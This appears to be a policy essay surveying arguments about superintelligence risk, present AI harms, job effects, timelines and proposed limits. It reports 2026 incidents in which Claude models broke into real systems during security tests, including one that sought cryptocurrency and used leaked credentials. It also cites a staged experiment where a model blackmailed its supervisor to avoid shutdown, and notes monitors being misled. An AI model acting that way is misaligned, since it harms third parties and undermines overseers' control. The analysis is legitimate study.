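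The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their paper *AI Survival Stories*, argue that if people keep replacing AI systems and frustrating their aims, the systems have less reason to stay within what people permit. Rival states keep the peace partly because each can hurt the other, but humans may be unable to deter something vastly more powerful than they are.

Several superintelligences might be safer than one. Suppose each has an even chance of sharing human aims. If there is only one, humanity has an even chance of getting all the resources or none. If there are many, and they bargain instead of fighting, those that share human aims end up with about half the resources. Most people would prefer a guaranteed half to an even chance of everything. But Cappelen and colleagues warn that the machines might fight, or that the safe ones might be less capable.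 Carlsmith adds that machines meant to check one another might join forces, or might all stop serving people at once.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Thorstad's critique does not apply to an argument that doesn't assume AI will seek power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to run. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence simply because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, people lose both kinds of influence.

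Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending about 70%. If machines did most of the work, people would have less to spend, and firms would have less reason to make what people want. A firm that kept humans in charge would lose business to one that did not. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

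The political argument is similar. States extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies would need neither. In culture, a belief that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but machines could keep spreading it. Each change makes the others harder to resist, since companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making each AI system do what its designers intend is not enough.

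The doubtful step in the argument is that people who became unnecessary would also become powerless. Retired people do no paid work, yet they keep their savings and their votes. Norway has remained a democracy even though its large oil revenues depend little on most citizens' labour. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and many other oil states are autocracies. Rights can apparently outlast the conditions that produced them, at least for some decades, but people who lack rights when such revenues begin may struggle to win them.

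Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down. He argues that people would notice, organise and fight back, and that the mere expectation of very able machines might cause upheaval before they exist. Such resistance has a mixed record. Cappelen and colleagues note that the Luddites' campaign against textile machinery failed and that labour unrest has usually only delayed automation, though New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Jedlička is surely right to expect conflict, but strikes work because employers need the strikers, so resistance is most likely to succeed early, while employers still need human workers.

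Evidence of the process is scarce and mostly concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tracks user-rated chatbot conversations and finds that signs of users adopting distorted beliefs rose markedly from June 2025. Some of the rise could come from changes in who uses or rates chatbots, and the rise is little evidence of whether governments or firms need people less.

### How hard it would be to kill everyone

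Kulveit and colleagues think that disempowerment could end in extinction. Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, led a 2025 study of whether AI could cause extinction, which he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether a machine could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and a scenario did not count as extinction if anyone survived.

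They concluded that firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, because people are too scattered and there would be less ash than the dinosaurs faced. They considered disease a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone, but the machine would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

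The third route was to heat the planet deliberately. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and last for centuries or longer. A few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

Vermeer's team thought that to cause human extinction, a machine would have to aim for it, control the weapons or factories involved, be able to persuade people to help and to hide the work, and be able to carry on after society collapsed. They judged this immensely difficult but not impossible. Vermeer opposes halting AI development over this risk. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the gases, watching for pandemics and paying for AI safety research, most of which would be useful anyway.

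The study gives good reason to doubt that extinction would be easy. It is less reassuring about control, because conquerors usually rule many more people than they kill, and a machine already in charge could take as long as it liked to cause extinction. The study's claim that a machine would have to intend extinction is also debatable, since humans have wiped out many species without intending to. A superintelligence might find a method that the study does not cover, but nobody can usefully estimate how likely that is.

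### The incidents of 2026

No AI system has yet had a realistic chance of taking over the world, so the evidence mostly concerns whether developers can make systems behave as intended. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

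In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that programmers use to install most Python software. It needed an email address to open an account there, so it tried to get a phone number, and tried to find cryptocurrency to get the number, before finding a free email service. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used a password or key leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In a second case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. In a third, an internal research model stopped once it realised that its targets were real, but when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually carried on. The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

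Anthropic reported the first three cases in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and at the time regarded them as closer to operational failures. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. But in reruns with clearer signs that the internet was real, it behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now judges that the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no attempt at concealment, no coordination with other agents and no aims beyond the assigned task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a British government test that had deliberately given it internet access.

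Mythos 5's search for money and a phone number is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence, since both were only means to finish a task. The case also weakens Thorstad's appeal to models' moral understanding, because a model can evidently identify the right action without taking it. In another test, Claude Fable 5 found excuses for fixing prices, a practice it had earlier called unethical.

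But none of the four cases involved a bid for lasting power or an attempt to avoid shutdown. Evidence of self-preservation comes mainly from staged experiments, such as one cited by Cappelen and colleagues in which a Claude model tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's models were also running without their usual safeguards and had been told to attack something. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. This suggests that developers can reduce such behaviour, though 30% is still high.

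None of these figures, good or bad, shows how a superintelligence would behave. Tarsney and Carlsmith expect the temptation to take over to be strongest when a machine can do so with little risk, and no test has put a model in that position. Developers would need to notice a change in behaviour before then, and that may be getting harder. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. The company adds that monitoring gets harder to improve as models advance. The UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

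## The case for putting present harms first

Governments have limited time, money and expertise to spend on AI. Many people who study its social effects want governments to first address the harm it already does.

### Certain harms and known remedies

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied to the pause letter of March 2023 through Gebru's research institute, DAIR. They complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as companies taking people's data without payment, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" leads people to trust the systems too much and to blame machines for what their builders do. They also asked for transparency, including disclosure of training data and model designs.

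That June, a *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a demand Huw Price discusses in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Bender listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by software that manages workers, and discrimination in housing and health care. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, pointed out that experts had been warning of present risks for years before Geoffrey Hinton's fears about AI made headlines.

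Those who put present harms first argue that these harms certainly exist, have identifiable victims and firms that can be held responsible, and respond to known remedies such as audits and disclosure. They regard superintelligence as conjecture, with none of these features. The point about remedies seems the strongest, because a policy's value depends on how much harm it prevents. If nobody knows which law would make superintelligence safer, a law that halves a much smaller harm may do more good. But not knowing what would work is also a reason to fund research, which costs little compared with most policies.

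Agüera y Arcas and three academics argue in *Fears about AI’s existential risk are overdone, says a group of experts* (2023) that reducing present harms is also the best protection against later ones. Requiring AI systems to disclose information about themselves honestly, for example, would help with both. Other rules might help with one at the expense of the other. Restricting the open release of models could keep a dangerous system out of circulation, but it would make models harder to inspect and monopolies harder to prevent.

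More recently, a columnist for ITWeb, a South African technology publication, accepted that future risks deserve investigation but recommended starting with failures people can investigate now. When an AI agent "goes rogue", the columnist would look first for excessive permissions, exposed passwords and poor supervision. This is good advice for the Claude incidents, which began with a setup mistake, but that mistake does not explain the recklessness Anthropic later found in the models.

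### Bias, fraud and a false president

A strong example is a program that hospitals and insurers across the United States used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs and treated them as a measure of need. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Black patients made up 17.7% of the people it selected, but would have made up 46.5% if it had treated equally sick patients alike. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed what the program predicted, the bias fell by 84%. The case had a clear harm, a responsible firm and a remedy, though measuring the bias required access to patients' records.

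The people responsible for fraud are harder to reach through regulation. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Disclosure rules for AI developers would probably not have stopped criminals who already had the software. The employee might have prevented the loss by phoning the real chief financial officer.

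The same month, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning it. Regulators fined him $6 million, though a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. Biden won easily, and it is unclear whether the calls kept many people at home. The effects of a lot of political manipulation are similarly unclear.

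### Is AI taking jobs?

Lost jobs could affect far more people than any of these cases, but the evidence about them is also the least certain.

The best-known study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by "exposure", an estimate of how readily language models could do their tasks. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, while employment in the other three fifths grew by about 10%. Young workers' employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

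Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in other occupations, and most of the adjustment came from firms hiring fewer young people. The figure therefore does not mean that 19% of young people in exposed jobs were dismissed or replaced. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured AI's effect, but some evidence supports one. The declines are concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when technology firms are excluded. However, the gap shrinks when they allow for differences in education between occupations, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT was released. National surveys also show a smaller gap.

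*Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found a similar pattern in French hiring. According to Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and by 8% in the least exposed from November 2022 to March 2026. Their departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% and 6% respectively. In a survey of about 6,000 firms, the 600 or so that used AI intensively had hired fewer young people than the trend elsewhere would suggest, but their total employment did not differ significantly. The survey measured AI use only in early 2026, long after the hiring gap opened, so it is hard to say that AI use came first.

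In Canada, by contrast, Statistics Canada examined labour force surveys from 2006 to August 2026 and found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased job separations. According to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 in jobs with little exposure to AI fell from 4% in the six months before November 2022 to 3.3% in the six months before August 2026. In jobs that AI could more easily replace, it fell only from 3.2% to 3%. If AI were the main cause, one would expect the larger fall in the second group. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, thinks tariffs, immigration and the aftermath of the pandemic make AI's contribution hard to isolate. But the Bank of Canada did find that unemployed people have had more difficulty finding work in highly exposed occupations since 2019, a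 period that begins three years before ChatGPT.

An International Monetary Fund paper on more than 700 million job advertisements in 110 economies found that demand in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by almost 10% relative to others. SunStar's *IMF: AI shifts jobs, raises demand for new skills* reports that the decline levelled off once AI could do tasks that take a person about an hour. Both this and the widening gap in American payrolls can be true. If firms hire 10% fewer beginners each year than they used to, the number of young people in those jobs keeps falling for several years, even though the shortfall in hiring stays the same.

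The evidence on age is also puzzling. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) describes an indicator based on French vacancies, from the credit insurer Coface and a research group. It shows that in exposed occupations, vacancies are falling at about the same rate for posts that require over four years' experience as for posts that require less than one. This is hard to reconcile with the payroll data, unless firms that advertise fewer senior posts are also keeping their existing senior staff.

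The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, which seems right. A graduate cannot know whether an accounting firm would have hired her if AI didn't exist, and neither can a regulator. The contrast between certain present harms and speculative future ones is therefore much weaker for jobs than for fraud or biased medical software.

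### The argument from motive

Some critics also argue that AI companies benefit from talk of superintelligence whether or not they believe it. Saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, and *Nature*'s editors wrote that this image encourages investment. Bender made the same complaint to the BBC in 2026. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she calls such warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that distracts from environmental damage and exploited workers. The ITWeb columnist observes that the industry first asked for money to deliver abundance and now asks for more because of the dangers.

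Companies might also gain from regulation prompted by fear of AI. Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors warn that if governments let only a few companies deploy large language models, those companies could amass undemocratic power and overcharge everyone else. *Nature*'s editors worried instead that talk of an all-powerful machine weakens the case for regulating the industry. Companies could want strict rules for newcomers and weak ones for themselves. But since self-interest could explain both support for regulation and opposition to it, it is poor evidence of what anyone believes.

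A claim can benefit the person who makes it and still be true. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but the danger of fire is real. Dismissing the risk from AI can also be self-serving, since an AI company that wants to avoid strict rules gains if the public thinks extinction is a fantasy. Agüera y Arcas leads a team at Google, but that is no reason to reject his article, which accepts that most researchers raising the alarm are sincere.

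Some people have given up jobs or money over the same fears. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* team, resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the demand. These decisions are good evidence that both men meant what they said, though they could still be wrong.

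*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) asks why the executives who signed the extinction statement don't shut down their data centres if they think current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. An executive could answer that the danger lies in later systems, or that a less careful rival would take over. The second answer is convenient for the companies, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is honest. That is a good reason to want the independent testing that the ITWeb columnist recommends, and not to rely on companies' own accounts of their products, whether alarming or reassuring.

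### How small a risk can governments ignore?

Price, a philosopher, objects to *Nature*'s dismissal of the risk of an AI catastrophe, though he does not say how likely one is. He appeals to a principle he calls "big bang, low bar", which holds that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In 1986 engineers warned that cold weather could make seals fail in the space shuttle *Challenger*'s rocket boosters. Managers overruled them and seven people died, whereas AI might put about eight billion lives at stake.

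Price suggests the safety record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Anyone who sets aside the risk from AI must therefore be almost certain that it is negligible. Price argues that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be so certain, particularly when leading researchers such as Stuart Russell disagreed. He accepts that eminent scientists are on both sides, but thinks the burden of proof falls much more heavily on those who dismiss the danger.

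Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however improbable it is. Price answers a similar objection by saying that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His principle also applies to finite losses. A one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, fewer than road accidents cause worldwide in a day, while a 1% chance amounts to 80 million. These figures leave out future generations, but the result depends heavily on the probability, which is what the two sides dispute. The comparison with aviation is also hard to apply, because a "flight" could mean a single new model or the whole attempt to build superintelligence.

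Price's principle is a good reason to investigate the risk, but it does not show that governments should put that risk first. A minister could pay for research on superintelligence and still spend most of the budget on fraud and bias. Price wants the same community to work on both kinds of risk, partly because decisions about today's technology may limit what people can do later.

The two kinds of risk may also overlap. On a RAND panel of five researchers, two said that AI poses an existential risk, two said that it does not, and one was unsure. Benjamin Boudreaux, who said yes, feared that harms already happening, such as mistrust and damage to institutions, would gradually worsen until people could no longer lead meaningful lives. If he is right, governments that tackle present harms are already working on one existential risk. That work would do much less to address his colleague Jeff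 Alstott's worry that AI could give someone the knowledge to bring back smallpox.

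## The case for preparing for superintelligence now

Anyone who wants governments to prepare for superintelligence has to compare that work with work on fraud or biased software, where the benefits are easier to see. The usual method is expected value, which averages the possible results of a choice according to how likely each one is. The expected benefit of a unit of effort is

benefit = p × H × s

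where p is the probability of the harm if nobody makes the effort, H is the size of the harm, and s is the share of the risk that the effort removes. Economists and charities often call s tractability.

### A toy example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a government can spend $10 million on one of two problems. Faulty medical software will certainly kill 10,000 people, and the money would prevent 1% of those deaths, so the expected benefit is 1 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 lives. Superintelligence has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and the money would remove a millionth of that risk. The expected benefit is then 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 80 lives, so fixing the software is the slightly better choice.

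Other values of p and s give very different results for the money spent on superintelligence:

| Probability of catastrophe (p) | Lives saved if s is 1 in 100 million | If s is 1 in 1 million | If s is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.08 | 8 | 800 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 80 | 8,000 |
| 10% | 8 | 800 | 80,000 |

If s is one in a million, spending on superintelligence is the better choice once p passes 1.25%. If s is one in 100 million, the software is better even when p is 10%. A tenfold change in either input has the same effect on the result, so the less certain one matters more, and that is probably s. A good test for dangerous behaviour might remove far more than a millionth of the risk, while a committee whose advice is ignored would remove none. Spending could even make s negative, for example if a government announced how powerful superintelligence would be and prompted a rival to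 build it faster.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, believes that s is high. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says the right choices can make the risks very small, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

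### Objections to the arithmetic

This arithmetic invites comparison with Pascal's wager. Price replies that the probability of an AI catastrophe is far from tiny, but that is not enough, because the chance that the $10 million itself prevents the catastrophe is p × s, which is only one in 100 million even when p is 1%. A better reply is that governments often pay for things that are individually unlikely to matter, such as the inspection of a single car. Ten thousand grants that each removed a millionth of the risk would together remove about 1% of it if their effects added up. They may not, since the hundredth safety team might repeat the work of the first.

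The toy example counts only people alive now. Some philosophers would add everyone who might live later. If a trillion future people counted equally, the 80 lives in the middle of the table would become about 10,000. Other philosophers answer that someone who never exists has lost nothing, or that we owe more to people who already exist. The case for preparing doesn't require settling this dispute, because some figures in the table exceed 100 without counting future people. But if future people are left out, the case depends more heavily on p and s.

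Leaving out future people also makes delay look worse. Bostrom, whose 2014 book warned of the dangers, told New Humanist that any path to a really great future must sooner or later pass through superintelligence. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a third of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 20 million more deaths, or 0.25% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. It therefore makes sense to someone who thinks a year of research would achieve much more than that, but not to someone who thinks the risk is negligible.

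The inputs are also guesses. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the risk of AI killing everyone at more than 10% over the next decade. Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, while Yann LeCun thinks the risk is lower than that of an asteroid strike. These estimates do not all cover the same period. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told the news agency AFP that such percentages are "absolutely unscientific", though he too wants governments to regulate AI.

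Surveys do not solve the problem. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Some were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. Others were asked how likely this was to happen because humans could not control AI. Their median was 10%, the figure that Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recently gave to the broadcaster TVW. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it cannot be more likely than the disaster from any cause, and the answers evidently depend a good deal on how the question is asked.

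However, a government that refuses to guess and spends nothing on superintelligence is still acting as if p × s were very low. It can at least check whether a policy would be worthwhile across the whole range of plausible guesses. Cheap research often would be, while a permanent ban on a technology that might cure diseases is much less likely to be.

### Lead time

One argument for preparing now is that rules take years to make, so if governments wait for clearer evidence, it may come too late. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force only in August 2024. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Over the previous four years, AI models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the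 code at major AI companies. Yoshua Bengio told New Humanist that people had decades to respond to climate change and might not have as long with AI. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, a September 2026 article for Time, Miotti urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

Governments that act early may adopt the wrong rules. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no provisions for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, so legislators had to add some later. They could do so because the law had not yet passed, and laws are harder to change once they have. New Humanist's article warns that frightened democracies tend to take shortcuts, and recommends laws that are limited in scope and easy to reverse. It notes that the AI Act requires periodic reviews but has no expiry date that would force legislators to reconsider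 it.

Research can also start too early. When more than 1,000 people asked for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought researchers could do little with the extra time, because the models of the day were too weak to show the behaviour that worried people. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, since current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers. This is a reasonable defence of waiting to do the experiments but a weaker defence of waiting to make laws, because a legislature that had started in 2023 might have had a law ready by now.

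### How soon people expect it

The time left to prepare depends on when superintelligence might arrive, and forecasts of that also depend on how the question is worded. In 2016 AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061. In the late 2023 survey the date was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey only a year before. But when researchers were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, the date was 2116, 69 years later. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too.

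For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel between 20 April and 11 May when most panellists would agree that AGI existed. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. That standard is much higher than the ability of a typical human, though well short of superintelligence.

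The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments, also said 80% and gave a median year of 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so the experts' forecast implies only about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). On the same assumption, the experts gave a one-in-four chance of arrival by 2039, or about 20% overall. A law that takes three years to make would have to be under way by 2036 to be ready by 2039.

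Progress may be faster than the panel expects. In the same survey, the institute asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert takes. The median forecasts were between three and four hours, but a model had already reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed. The experts also gave an 11% chance that by 2040 AI would matter as much as the rise of humans did.

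People who build AI expect faster progress than the public does. In *The AI expectations gap*, an Anthropic study, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of the company's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults for the study in August 2026, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff the same month. A further poll of 7,613 adults in September put the public figure at 44%. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030.

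Anthropic's staff know the technology far better than the public does. They also chose to work there, profit if investors share their optimism, and do a lot of programming, which AI does unusually well. Events in mathematics have supported their optimism so far. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's Claude model, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. But a machine that can make such a discovery need not be superintelligent in every other field.

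Some people no longer consider superintelligence distant. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote after Alpöge's announcement that "superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams reports that Hinton gave Congress "maybe a year" to act. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said he expected "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. Others disagree. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, also quoted by Common Dreams, sees no risk that superintelligence is coming and worries instead about the people who control today's software.

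### Commitments triggered by what models can do

Governments and companies could tie rules to a model's measured abilities instead of a predicted date for superintelligence. For instance, a developer might promise not to release a model that can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus until independent testers have tried and failed to get the instructions out of it. People who expect superintelligence in two years and people who expect it in 50 could both accept such a rule, because it places little burden on developers until a model has that ability. The rule can also be prepared in advance, which answers much of the argument from lead time.

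Amodei has moved in this direction. In June 2026 he called for mandatory tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and he thought more aggressive regulation might be needed if AI became more threatening, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By the autumn he favoured checkpoints at which a model that reached a set level of capability could not advance further or be deployed without evidence of specific safety properties, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

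Such commitments work only if the tests are reliable. A model might hide what it can do, or become capable of something dangerous between tests. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a model may become, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. They fear that companies would keep taking the same risks, but with official approval. A company can also change a promise that becomes inconvenient. Gulf News reports that Anthropic this year removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, arguing that less careful rivals would take over if it stopped alone. That gives governments a reason to make the commitments binding on everyone.

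### Limits, delays and bans

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under their proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the limits could loosen as safeguards improve and people become more capable, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman argue that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be difficult to control if it far exceeded human understanding, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

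They suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the model's average penalty in next-word prediction, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and one that always gave it a probability of one in a hundred would have a perplexity of 100. The measure is easy to compute and works on any text. But reinforcement learning, tools and more time to work on a problem can all make a model more capable without improving its perplexity. It is also hard to use perplexity to set a limit relative to human ability, because language models already predict text better than people do. A News reports that OpenAI would use other evaluations alongside it.

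The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That seems sensible, but the UK AI Security Institute has found that monitoring is already getting harder, so a strict threshold might require developers to stop quite soon. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, nobody can tell how much it would restrain OpenAI.

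On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. He calls the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, since AI is increasingly helping to build its successors.

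In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calculates that if we are six model generations away from losing control of AI, waiting 14 days per generation would gain 84 days. The true gain could be smaller, because Anthropic can keep using its previous model for research during each wait. Häggström thinks a company that believes it may destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do. Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely.

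Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If so, his disagreement with people who want to stop is mostly about China and enforcement. Otherwise, they disagree about the risk itself, or about how much risk the benefits justify.

Others want governments to ban superintelligence outright, and two members of the US Congress have introduced a bill to do so. A ban avoids having to prove that each new model is safe, but lawmakers would have to define superintelligence. Many systems already surpass humans at particular intellectual tasks, and a developer might not know a model was superintelligent until after training it. A ban might therefore have to cover the training of any model above a certain size, including some that would have been harmless.

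A national ban would also leave other countries free to continue. In November 2026 about a hundred protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco demanded a treaty between the United States and China, modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968. HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race* quotes one of them, former software engineer Zack M. Davis, as saying that if one company or country stopped alone, its competitors would take a dangerous lead.

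Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI, because the two governments distrust each other and both think they have to win. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek translation of an article in Foreign Affairs, Trager (2026) proposes an international body to set standards for AI, modelled partly on the bodies that govern global finance. It could agree on tests and thresholds before either country was willing to slow down, but governments would still have to enforce them.

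## What present-day AI can do, and what that shows about its limits

Forecasts of superintelligence usually start from what AI can do now. In late 2026, AI is far above the human level on some tasks and below it on others that humans find easy. People who expect superintelligence soon can therefore cite many rapidly rising scores, and people who doubt it can cite many mistakes that no child would make.

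### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

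METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method behind its earlier measurements. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent makes six attempts at each task, and reviewers look for runs that passed by cheating. METR then fits a curve to the results:

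P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

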